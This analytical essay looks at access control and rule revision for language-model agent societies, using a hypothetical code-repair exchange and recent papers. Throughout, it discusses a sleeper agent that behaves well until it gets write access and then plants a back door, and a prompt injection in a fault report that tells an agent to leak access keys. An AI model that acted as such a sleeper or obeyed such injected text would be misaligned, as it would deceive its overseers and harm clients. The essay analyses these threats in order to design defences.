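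Suppose a write to the repository has a risk of 0.9 and A scores 0.98 on all five parts of trust. The ratio is 0.98⁵/0.9, or about 1.0. If A then opens an anonymous web page and its score for sources drops to 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.31. A's reputation has not changed, but the system now has a reason to stop the write.

However, some thresholds make trust irrelevant. In one case study, Shi and colleagues use a threshold of 1.2 for an action with a risk of 0.9. Trust cannot exceed 1, so the ratio of trust to risk cannot exceed 1.11, and even a perfectly trusted agent could not act alone. That may be a sensible policy for dangerous actions, but it depends only on the risk score.

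Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail, but it concerns only the prediction of an agent's behavior. It shows that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. This follows from Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. A gate can refuse a forbidden write when C attempts it, without having predicted the attempt. Its limitation is that it cannot detect a back door in a permitted write, and a trust score does not solve that problem.

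### Whether good conduct should earn permissions

Tying write access to reputation makes sense if past conduct predicts future conduct, if conduct on small jobs predicts conduct on large ones, and if the exchange detects a loss of trust before serious harm is done. Two cases test these assumptions. In the first, C, the sleeper, asks for write access after 50 good repairs. In the second, A is honest and already has write access, but a fault report contains a prompt injection, in this case a hidden instruction to copy the repository's access keys into a public file.

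Past conduct helps predict carelessness. An agent that has broken a quarter of its repairs will probably break more, and a score requirement keeps it out. The requirement doesn't stop C, which behaves well just long enough to meet it. Suppose 1,000 agents apply for write access, of which 590 are honest and reliable, 400 are careless and 10 are sleepers like C. A requirement that removes all the careless agents raises the share of sleepers among the remaining agents from 1% to 1.7%. The exchange is safer overall, but anyone who takes a high score as proof of honesty is slightly more likely to be wrong.

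A's record is also misleading because it shows how A behaves with ordinary documents. If one fault report in 1,000 is hostile, there is an 82% chance that A saw none in its first 200 jobs.

An agent's record on small jobs is good evidence of its skill but weak evidence of whether it would cheat for a larger gain. In the betrayal calculation above, an agent with an honest career worth 20 had no reason to cheat for less than that. Fifty repairs on private copies, where cheating would gain only 2 each time, therefore cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that is waiting for a gain of 30. They also don't show how A handles an order to leak keys, since A has no keys to leak on those jobs. The exchange could test this by planting decoy instructions and fake keys in trial jobs. The test would show whether A is easy to mislead, but C would pass it.

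The argument is weakest on timing. C keeps its write access until the exchange discovers the back door. Even if C's first recognised failure drops its score below the requirement and the gate revokes its access immediately, the bad change has by then reached every client.

As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access can block future reads, but it cannot recall information that someone has already received, and it may not cancel a request that another service is already processing. If A has published the keys, the exchange has to replace them whether or not it revokes A's access.

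Lowering A's score would also misplace the blame. On the next clean fault report, A is as reliable as it was before the attack. The exchange should end the session, remove the hostile document and check what A did after reading it. A long suspension makes sense only if A turns out to be unusually easy to mislead.

### More trust and more exposure

Trust can also lead an honest agent to share more information than necessary. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations between a keeper, which holds sensitive information, and a seeker, which needs some of it. In one scenario, the seeker is planning a budget and asks what a project team costs. The keeper needs to give only the total, but it may add names and individual salaries.

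Xu and colleagues ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, including office work, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony. They set the keeper's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured over-exposure, the share of conversations in which the keeper revealed more than the task required. The table gives the results for AgentScope, the main software framework in the study:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
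|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Over-exposure rose with trust for every model. Urgent or unexpected requests had an average over-exposure rate of 41%, compared with 20% for attacks in which the seeker impersonated someone else. The urgent or unexpected requests seem to have been more plausible than the impersonations.

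The framework affected over-exposure about as much as trust did. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust level, over-exposure was 12% in the AgentScope framework and 38% in the AutoGen framework. This 26-percentage-point difference equals the average increase from the lowest to the highest trust level across the three frameworks tested.

Xu and colleagues call the pattern the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, because they report that trust raises task success as well as exposure. Their evidence that it raises success is weak, because the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, about 5% at low trust and 71% at high trust, are the same as its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success plots exposure. It is still plausible that a more open keeper completes more tasks.

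Some of the increase in exposure is built into the experiment, because a higher trust setting directly made the keeper refuse requests less strictly and give more detail. The seekers did not earn that trust through a record of good conduct. The study shows what can happen when an agent relaxes its safeguards for a trusted partner, as an exchange would do if it based permissions on reputation.

Two defences reduced over-exposure at high trust. One divided the sensitive information among several keepers, so that no single keeper could reveal all of it. With Llama-3-8B, this cut the share of conversations with over-exposure from 71% to 38% at high trust, but raised it from 5% to 15% at low trust, partly because the extra messages between keepers counted as slight exposure. The other defence added a guardian agent that checked replies before the keeper sent them, which gave rates of 36% at high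 trust and 9% at low trust.

### Trust-Gated Capability Control

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, claim to break this paradox by making permissions depend on several kinds of trust. ("Capability" here means permission.) Their design has five layers:

- Epistemic trust concerns whether the agent's claims are accurate and its confidence justified.
- Behavioural trust concerns whether it acts cooperatively.
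- Role trust concerns whether it keeps to its assigned role.
- Social trust concerns its accountability to other agents.
- Institutional trust concerns its compliance with the system's governance, for instance in audits.

Each layer has its own checks and its own Beta score. A coupling operator then lowers the scores of layers that depend on a weak one. If T_ℓ is the score of layer ℓ, its effective score is

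E_ℓ = T_ℓ · Π_{k<ℓ} (1 − C_ℓk(1 − T_k)),

where C_ℓk, between 0 and 1, is how strongly layer ℓ depends on the earlier layer k. Suppose that an agent has an epistemic score of 0.2 and scores of 0.9 on the other four layers, and that each of those four depends on the epistemic layer with a strength of 0.5. Their effective scores are 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54. The reasoning is that an agent that is often wrong can do harm however cooperative it seems.

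Next, the controller combines the effective scores with a power mean:

Φ = (Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · E_ℓ^p)^(1/p).

The weights α_ℓ add up to 1. Because p is negative, low scores have a disproportionate influence on Φ. In the example, the ordinary average of the five original scores is 0.76, but with equal weights and p = −2, Φ is only 0.36. As p becomes more negative, Φ approaches the lowest effective score.

A permission has a threshold for Φ and can have separate thresholds for particular layers. An agent receives the permission only if it meets all of them. The controller repeats the calculation at every step and revokes the permission as soon as the agent no longer meets every threshold.

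### What the guarantee covers

Nipu and colleagues prove that if one layer's score is at most δ, the agent loses every permission with a threshold above κδ, where

κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p).

This holds however high the other scores are, so C could not make up for a failed layer by being agreeable. It also holds without coupling, because it depends only on the power mean.

The weights can weaken the guarantee, because they are adaptive. The controller gives more weight to layers that have recently caused harm, which leaves less for the others. With δ = 0.2 and p = −2, the bound κδ is 0.45 for five equal weights and 0.89 if the smallest weight falls to 0.05. The table compares this bound with the actual value of Φ for the agent in the example, with the remaining weight divided equally among the other four layers:

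| Weight of the failed epistemic layer | Φ | Bound κδ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

In the last row, the controller has put most of its weight on the right layer and Φ is low, but the guarantee is weak because it uses the smallest weight on any layer. Using the failed layer's own weight would give a tighter bound. The first row is the dangerous case. If earlier incidents all involved agents exceeding their roles, the epistemic layer may have little weight when C attacks through it, and C would keep a permission with a threshold of 0.45.

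One way to limit this problem is to set p = −6. The bound is then 0.26 for equal weights and 0.33 for a smallest weight of 0.05, so the weights matter much less. Another is to use per-layer thresholds, which do not depend on the weights. If write access requires an epistemic score of at least 0.6, an agent at 0.2 loses it whatever Φ is. For the most important permissions, these minimum scores may decide most cases.

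The rule for adapting the weights has a further flaw. It makes each weight proportional to exp(η·r_ℓ), where r_ℓ is a recent average of the share of harm attributed to layer ℓ, and η sets how strongly the weights respond. Nipu and colleagues claim that the weights will do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. But their proof comes from a method that adds up all past losses, whereas their formula uses a recent average. With their recommended η for 100 steps, about 0.36, the weights would stay between 0.18 and 0.26 even if one layer caused all the harm. Lowering a weight to 0.05 would require an η of about 2.8. Setting η high enough for the weights to adapt substantially could undermine the guarantee.

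The guarantee applies only once a score has fallen. Nipu and colleagues assume that each layer has a noisy but informative check, but if C's back door passes all five checks, every score stays high and C keeps its permissions.

### The simulation behind it

Nipu and colleagues tested the design in a numerical simulation of a single agent, without running any language models. The agent passed about 90% of its checks until step 80. Its epistemic reliability then fell to 30%, while its behavioural reliability was 93%. Over 400 runs with p = −6 and a threshold of 0.55, the controller revoked the permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

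That speed probably harms honest agents. With the failure penalty of 3 used in the simulation, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75 on each layer. If the higher layers depend fully on the epistemic one, their effective scores are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With equal weights, Φ is then about 0.58, only 0.03 above the threshold. Each layer's score has a standard deviation of about 0.05 from chance alone, so an honest agent would often lose the permission.

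Weaker coupling would give honest agents more leeway but slow the response. With no coupling, the epistemic score would have to fall to about 0.43 before Φ crossed the threshold, which would take roughly 20 to 30 steps. The reported delay therefore suggests strong coupling and a thin margin. Nipu and colleagues do not report the rate of wrongful revocation, which an exchange would need to judge the trade-off.

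The design would also do little to help A when it reads the hostile fault report. With the simulation's forgetting factor of 0.985, one failed check lowers a settled epistemic score from 0.75 to 0.72. A controller that tolerates ordinary mistakes will usually tolerate this one too, even though it may leak the keys.

### Permissions that do not depend on reputation

Mandatory access control deals with hostile documents more directly. A central policy sets what is allowed, and agents cannot change it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that takes this approach. Developers give every tool, agent and database fixed labels that indicate, for example, whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its actions are. SEAgent tracks where information travels as the agents work. One rule blocks an agent from making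 a sensitive write if unfiltered material from outside has reached that agent.

This rule would stop A from publishing the keys after reading the hostile fault report, even if A had a perfect reputation. It would not lower A's score or restrict its next job. SEAgent also tracks information as it passes from one agent to another. In one case study, an untrusted search agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traces the request back to the search agent and therefore blocks it.

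On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions in realistic tasks, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from one another. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, but both results depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people then correct them.

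To measure lost usefulness, they used a different benchmark, API-Bank, which tests whether agents call the right tools with the right arguments. The first three rows show tasks rewritten as a single request. The others show the original conversations, for which SEAgent used an additional memory component:

| Task | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
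| Single request, two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Single request, three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| Conversation, one tool | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Conversation, two tools | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Conversation, three or more tools | 66.7% | 77.8% |

In the conversations, overall correctness was 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without it. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools, correctness was 24 percentage points lower with SEAgent. The security rules may not be responsible, because in the single-request version SEAgent also did worse on two-tool tasks even though it wrongly blocked none of them. The memory component or chance could explain much of the loss.

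SEAgent wrongly blocked only two harmless single-request tasks. In both, an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The exchange would face this problem constantly, because almost every repair begins with a fault report from outside and ends with a change to code. A strict rule against that sequence would stop the exchange's main business. Instead, the exchange could let fault reports influence a private copy of the code and require an independent review before the change goes into the repository.

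Fixed labels also do not solve the problem of C. If the exchange labels C as trusted, SEAgent has no reason to block a back door that C adds on its own initiative. Ji and colleagues assume that trusted agents misbehave only when outside input prompts them to. If the exchange labels both C and B as untrusted, neither can use a tool above low sensitivity, however well B works. Ji and colleagues suggest that future versions could update labels based on an agent's history, but they defend fixed labels because people can predict and audit their effects.

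*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves the decision to the user instead. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When an agent calls a service, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and blocks the call if any are missing. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or add an event in June. It could book a particular flight only after the user allowed that booking, and it needed another permission to read the credit card.

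The exchange could use the same approach to let B change one directory for one client. B's reputation might influence the client's decision, but a higher score would not give B any access by itself. The drawback is that the user receives a stream of requests. AC4A can instead have a language model work out the missing permissions and either propose them for approval or grant them automatically. Sharma and Grossman call the automatic mode "YOLO" and say that it provides no security beyond a log. An attacker who misleads the model can obtain any permission it can grant.

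Their permissions also last until someone removes them. An agent that gets write access to change one calendar event could later use it to delete another event on the same day. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with case studies and do not measure how many attacks it stops or how many useful tasks it blocks. These papers therefore do not show whether user-granted permissions, fixed labels or reputation would work best on the exchange.

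### Which permissions can change automatically

The decision should depend on how much damage an agent can do before the exchange reacts. Of the 600 agents that met the score requirement, 10 are sleepers. If the exchange gives all 600 more work on private copies, and each sleeper spoils one repair before losing that work, 10 repairs fail, or 0.02 per agent. If it gives them write access to a repository that serves 500 clients, one bad change by each sleeper causes 5,000 failed repairs, or 8.3 per agent. If each sleeper makes another 20 bad changes before anyone notices, the figure rises to 175 per agent. Few agents would save the exchange enough by working without a review to make up for that loss.

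| How the permission should change | Examples on the exchange |
|---|---|
| Widen and narrow automatically | Number and size of jobs on private copies, access to public documentation, use of isolated test machines |
| Narrow automatically, but widen only with a person's approval | Writing to the shared repository, reading a client's confidential files |
| Require a person's approval for each use | Sending confidential data outside, deleting backups, changing the gate or its thresholds |

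Automatic widening is suitable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. The owner must still authorise it in advance and set a ceiling. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that can inform a decision and a source that has the authority to make it. For example, an agent can look up an approved recipient's address in a trusted directory, but it cannot treat a document as authority to add a new recipient. Similarly, a score of 0.90 is only evidence about B. It can unlock larger jobs only if the owner has adopted a rule that allows this, and only up to the limit in that rule.

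The ceiling has to apply to each operator as well as each agent. Zhou and Zhang give the example of two agents that share the task of buying one item. If each has permission to buy one, together they can buy two. C's operator could exploit the same gap by running 50 accounts that each stay within their own limit.

For write access, the gate should be able to suspend an agent at once but not to restore or extend its access, because a mistaken grant can harm every client, while a mistaken suspension usually causes some delay. Suspensions can still lead to lost tasks, as the strict rule did in the DynaTrust tests. If complaints alone could trigger a suspension, C's operator could use false ones to shut out A. The gate should therefore act on evidence it can check itself, such as an attempt to read a forbidden file, and a person should review the suspension quickly.

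A system can narrow an agent's access without cutting it off. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes responses between permission and refusal, such as giving a junior analyst a summary of a financial report with the clients' names removed. The paper reports no experiments, and a language model that writes the summary could itself reveal too much. On the exchange, a safer intermediate step would be to suspend A's direct write access and send its changes to a reviewer.

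Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person has time to look at the request. Someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. SEAgent's "always allow" option can turn one hurried approval into a permanent exception. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. For a repair, one approval could cover a specific set of changes to one client's files and expire when the job ends or the changes differ from those the person saw.

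## Rules revised by a controller outside the society

Somebody has to choose the score that an agent needs for write access, and the first choice will often be wrong. The owner of the exchange can correct it as any controller would, by repeatedly observing outcomes, comparing them with an objective, and adjusting a parameter or rewriting a rule.

The feedback loop is slow when harm is rare. Suppose that 2% of writes to the shared repository are harmful, and that raising the requirement from 0.80 to 0.85 would reduce this to 1.5%. The owner would need about 5,500 writes under each requirement for that difference to reach two standard errors and be distinguishable from chance. A controller that adjusts the requirement every few hundred writes will mostly be reacting to random variation. If clients discover back doors a month late, it will also be evaluating the current requirement using harm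 from writes accepted a month earlier.

The simplest controller is a person who reads the figures on a dashboard and changes a setting. A learning algorithm can adjust the numbers inside a rule by trying settings and keeping those that do well. A search program can propose whole rules, as in the automated search for constitutions mentioned earlier.

Human and algorithmic controllers treat the objective differently. If harmful writes fall to zero because nobody has write access any more, a person will notice that this wasn't the intended result, but an algorithm will score it as a success unless its objective also includes completed repairs. Whoever writes the objective therefore has great influence over the rules. The owner, who earns a commission, might choose to maximize the number of jobs. Clients would prefer repairs that still work a year later, and operators would prefer high fees.

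### Fines that follow the traffic

*Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) describes an outside controller that revises the rules for a society of older, rule-based agents. The example is a ring road with self-driving cars. Each norm consists of a requirement and a fine, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h with a fine of €100. A second norm sets a minimum distance between cars. The city council chooses the objectives (short trips and few halted cars) and the probability with which the system must achieve them.

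*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) gives each car a budget for breaking a norm. In one example, 60% of cars are willing to pay up to 2, 30% up to 3, and 10% nothing. If a car has a reason to speed whenever its budget covers the fine, a fine of 2 leaves 90% of cars with a reason to speed, a fine of 3 leaves 30%, and a fine of 4 leaves none. These percentages are upper limits on violations, because dense traffic may prevent a car from speeding even if it is willing to pay the fine.

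A monitor records whether the cars obeyed each norm and whether traffic met the council's objectives, along with the traffic density and any obstacle on the road. From these records, the controller trains a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. It can then compare

P(objectives met | norm obeyed) with P(objectives met | norm violated).

If the first is higher, the controller looks for fines that reduce violations. If the second is higher, obeying the norm does harm, and the controller looks for fines that allow more violations. The controller starts with the situation in which the objectives fail most often, tries new fines close to the current ones, and stops once the probability of success reaches the council's target.

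The controller cannot simply set every fine above the largest budget, because traffic might still jam if all the cars complied with unsuitable norms. Trying every combination of fines is also impractical. With budgets from 0 to 10, there are 12 fines worth testing for each norm, so five norms have 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations in each traffic situation. In a traffic simulator, the 2019 version, which handled one norm at a time, found suitable fines in fewer steps than search methods that ignored the recorded data.

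Sometimes the norm needs to change as well as the fine. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz had earlier used the same kind of network to revise norms that appeared ineffective, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use data from the running system to write and revise conditional prohibitions with deadlines. Their program is therefore a controller of the third kind, which proposes rules. They also note that the objectives may change over time, so that a norm that once worked no longer serves its purpose.

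### What the older proof requires

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that raising one fine while leaving the others unchanged never increases the upper limit on violations of any norm. The controller can therefore raise a fine when the aim is fewer violations. None of the controllers for language-model agents discussed below has a comparable guarantee.

The proof depends on assumptions that an exchange could rarely meet. The controller must know the agents' preferences, and those preferences must stay fixed. Agents with no reason to break a norm must also be able to obey it, but language-model agents break rules by mistake. If agent A accidentally spoils a tenth of its repairs, no fine will bring its failures to zero. The framework also assumes perfect monitoring and a fixed population.

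The agents' preferences must also be consistent, meaning that an agent's choice on one matter cannot depend on what it does about another. Suppose A prefers to test its repairs when it can deliver late, but to skip the tests when it has to deliver on time. A higher fine for late delivery could then lead to more untested repairs. The theorem does not cover such trade-offs, which are common in paid work.

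Some older theory may still apply to language-model agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines matching procedures, which pair participants, such as workers and employers, according to their stated preferences. It concludes that procedures designed for rational participants work as intended even more consistently with language-model agents than with people. In a strategy-proof procedure, an agent can never gain by misstating its preferences, so the designer doesn't need to know what they are. A controller that sets fines, however, needs to know roughly how much each agent would pay to break a rule. This may be hard to predict, since the merchants in the study by Yang and colleagues did not correct themselves when their prompt merely stated the reputation rule.

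### Steering agents by what they can see

A controller can change what agents know about one another instead of changing fines. In *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026), a learning algorithm decides at every step how much history each agent sees. The numbers below come from an earlier version, *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024).

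In the experiment, 20 agents built on Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, formed a random network in which each had about five neighbours. They repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours over 20 steps, with the same payoffs as in the RepuNet experiment. An agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Its prompt contained an instruction to earn as many points as possible and a note that it might meet the same partner several times.

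Chen and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. The reward was the total number of points that all the agents earned, with later points counting slightly less. After the first step, every agent saw the last moves in each of its pairings. The controller could add the long-term cooperation rates of the agent and its partner, or those of the agent and its neighbours as a group. The three baselines gave every agent the same kind of information throughout. Each result is an average over ten runs:

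| Information besides the last moves | Cooperation over all 20 steps | Cooperation in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the controller | 88% | 100% |
| Record of the neighbours as a group | 76% | 88% |
| None | 62% | 80% |
| Record of the partner | 11% | 4% |

The controller beat the best fixed policy by 12 percentage points. The most surprising result for anyone building a reputation system is in the last row, where showing agents their partner's record almost eliminated cooperation. In RepuNet and the donation game, records had the opposite effect.

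The start of the game may explain the difference. The agents had no history in the first step and cooperated about half the time, so many began with a poor record by chance. An agent that then defected in retaliation made its own record worse. Unlike RepuNet's agents, these agents could not switch away from a partner who had a bad record, so they had little use for the information except to punish.

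Tests on single agents suggest how the controller achieved its result. After both sides had defected, an agent that saw only the last moves cooperated in 49% of trials. Adding to the prompt that its neighbours rarely cooperated lowered this rate to 0%, while adding that they often cooperated raised it to between 68% and 100%, depending on the agent's own record. A controller can therefore raise the total score by telling agents when their neighbours often cooperate and withholding the information when they rarely do. A programmer could write that policy by hand, but Chen and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. The experiment shows that selective information can beat uniform information, but it does not show that the controller must learn what to select.

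The agents were also very sensitive to wording. When asked to act as if they were playing the game, they cooperated on the first move about half the time instead of always defecting. When the prompt gave cooperation rates as numbers, their behaviour flipped at thresholds such as 70%, so Chen and colleagues replaced the numbers with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". A policy trained on these reactions may stop working when an operator upgrades the agents' model.

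Chen and colleagues say that their method preserves the agents' autonomy because it does not change the payoffs or force any move. But the controller selects the facts each agent bases its choice on, and does so to serve an objective the agent does not share. Two partners earn 2 points in total if both defect and 5 if only one does, with all 5 going to the defector. The controller can therefore increase the total by leading an agent to cooperate with a partner that defects, even though the agent's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

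On the exchange, a controller rewarded for the number of completed deals might learn to hide C's failed repairs. The experiment could not reveal this danger because all 20 agents used the same model with the same goal, and none was a sleeper. Chen and colleagues' example prompt also does not mention the controller. Agents that knew about it might treat every missing record as a bad one, which would defeat the purpose of withholding records. The owner could let a controller hide old, minor failures that would only provoke retaliation, but should keep evidence of sabotage visible to clients.

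### Taxes, audits and circuit breakers

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a simulation built to measure what each setting available to a controller does. For every interaction between two agents, SWARM estimates the probability p that the interaction is beneficial, based on signs such as task progress and the amount of rework. Its measure of harm, called toxicity, is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. Welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs.

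The simulation has several levers:

- A transaction tax makes each exchange more expensive.
- Random audits check a share of interactions and penalise the violations they find.
- A circuit breaker temporarily freezes an agent whose recent toxicity exceeds a threshold.
- Reputation decay applies a forgetting factor, λ, to every reputation at the end of each period.

Aiersilan and Savitt report as their main finding that strict governance reduced welfare by 40%, from 181 to 109, without reducing toxicity, which was 0.300 in both scenarios. But the scenarios also had different payoffs, and the baseline had five agents while the strict scenario had seven, including an openly adversarial one. Keeping toxicity at 0.300 despite an extra attacker might even count as a success.

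The tests that changed one lever at a time are more informative. Each setting ran with five random seeds:

| Lever | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% to 10% | 0.294 to 0.300 | 136 to 109 |
| Audit probability | 0% to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Circuit-breaker threshold | 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |
| Circuit-breaker threshold | 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 to 0.335 | 109 to 38 |
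| Reputation decay (λ) | 1.00 to 0.70 | 0.292 to 0.303 | 118 to 108 |

Only the circuit breaker clearly reduced harm, and only at a threshold of 0.35, where toxicity was 8% lower than at the loosest setting but welfare was also 26% lower. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight the objective gives to harm.

An automatic controller might never find the 0.35 threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.65 changed nothing, and lowering it to 0.50 raised toxicity to 0.333 and slightly reduced welfare. A program that moves in small steps and keeps only improvements would reject 0.50 and never reach 0.35. It would also have to try some distant settings, which is risky on a live exchange but harmless in a simulation.

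Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the agents in these tests mostly followed fixed scripts and absorbed penalties without changing their behaviour, which makes the weak effects of taxes and audits less surprising. Their explanation that reputation decay discourages cooperative agents is also doubtful, because scripted agents have no motivation that decay could reduce.

### When the objective changes the result

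Another SWARM lever charges each agent a share ρ of the expected harm its interactions cause others. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, welfare fell from 262 to −68, but toxicity stayed at 0.315. The decline in welfare was linear, about 33 points for every 0.1 added to ρ, because the agents behaved the same way throughout and only the charge changed.

With ρ at 0, the welfare figure ignores harm to outsiders. At 0.5, it counts the harm once, split between the two agents in an interaction, and welfare is 97. At 1, it counts the harm twice, because each agent bears all of it. A controller that maximised this figure would set ρ to 0, which would leave the harm out of the figure without preventing any of it.

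Charging for harm can improve conduct if some part of the system responds to the charge. In a separate simulation with ρ = 1, Aiersilan and Savitt let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt. Toxicity was 34% lower than with a fixed threshold, and welfare was more than twice as high.

Their evidence on language-model agents is much more limited. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as scripted agents and earned a similar payoff (0.544 compared with 0.551). With Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, hostile instructions produced no statistically significant change in any of 19 comparisons over 54 episodes. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades.

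Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that their governance mechanisms transfer to language-model agents without modification. These tests show that the software can run with such agents and score their conduct. But none of the reported results compares different taxes, audit rates or circuit-breaker thresholds on language-model agents, so we don't know whether the effects in the table would hold for them. GPT-4o mini's reluctance to trade suggests the effects could differ a great deal. All the models tested are also old now.

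### Seven historical institutions

Two other studies changed the rules by hand, with no controller, and give an idea of how much a controller could gain. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical political systems into ways of organising a team of agents. In the version based on Tang China, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision before six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The agents all work on one user's task, so these are pipelines rather than societies with rival interests.

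Fei and colleagues compared the seven designs with a single agent on PinchBench, a set of 23 tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars. The table shows the average scores in per cent:

| Institution | Main feature | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No division of work | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
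| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of specialists | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | Review with revision | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviews, no revision | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Independent parallel units | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Vote by seven agents | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

On MiniMax, the best and worst designs were 57.1 points apart, but the worst was the single agent. The best and worst institutions were 45.2 points apart. The corresponding gaps were 58.6 points on Kimi and 60.5 points on Gemini.

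The Tang design came first on MiniMax but last on Gemini, so a rule that works well with one model can work badly with another. On Kimi, its reviewer kept rejecting plans, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without an approval. An exchange that requires a review before every write could run into the same problem when operators change models. It should limit the number of revisions and then refer the dispute to a person. If it approved the change automatically at that point, C could get a back door through by resubmitting it until the limit was reached.

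Choosing a new institution for each model would have helped a lot on PinchBench but hardly at all on ClaweBench. On PinchBench, the best single design for all three models was Edo, which averaged 61.2%. Choosing the best design for each model in hindsight would have raised the average by about 20 points, to 81.1%. On ClaweBench, a harder set of 104 multi-step tasks, the best and worst designs were only 8 to 12 points apart. The Qin-Han design averaged 43.4% across the models, and choosing the best design for each would have raised the average to 43.6%.

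Even the 20 points are probably an overestimate, because the same scores were used to choose the designs and to judge them, and each combination ran only once. The designs also differed in their number of agents and in the role descriptions in their prompts, so structure alone may not explain the gaps. Fei and colleagues propose a controller that would switch institutions as conditions change, but they did not build or test one.

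### House rules in a code market

The second study, *House Rules*, is closer to the exchange. It was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and reports 39 runs of a simulated economy in which language-model agents compete at poker, sell each other code and talk in a public chat.

With the same cooperative prompt, agents made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours when they could read public reviews, and 2.5 when they could not. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, got more cooperation by withholding partners' records. One likely reason for the difference is that a buyer in a market can use a review to choose a better seller or buy nothing, while Chen's agents had to keep playing with the same neighbours. A controller that learned to hide records in Chen's setting could therefore reduce trade in the market.

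Changing who paid had an even larger effect. Purchases rose from 12.2 under the original rule, where the buyer paid the seller, to 32.0 when the seller still received the payment but the buyer was not charged. If the owner of an exchange told a controller to maximise sales, the controller could do so by making every repair free to the client and paying the operators with the owner's money. Sales would then be high even if clients were ordering repairs they did not need.

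## Rules revised by the agents themselves

A controller pursues the objective its builder chose, which may not suit the agents and operators subject to its rules. Under self-rule, the members of a society propose and vote on rule changes.

The best-known case for self-rule comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. The right-hand column applies them to the repair exchange:

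| Ostrom's principle | On the exchange |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of who may use the shared repository |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Stricter reviews for payment code than for page layouts |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | A vote on the score required for write access |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Logs that operators and clients can inspect |
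| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then smaller jobs, then suspension |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A fast appeal against a false complaint |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The owner does not overturn votes at will |
| Several levels of organisation in large systems | Database specialists set their own rules within the general ones |

The two main reasons to let users change the rules are that they know from daily experience where a rule fails, and that they may follow a rule more readily if they helped write it. Ostrom's users were people who depended on the same resource for years and could not copy themselves, so neither reason automatically applies to agents.

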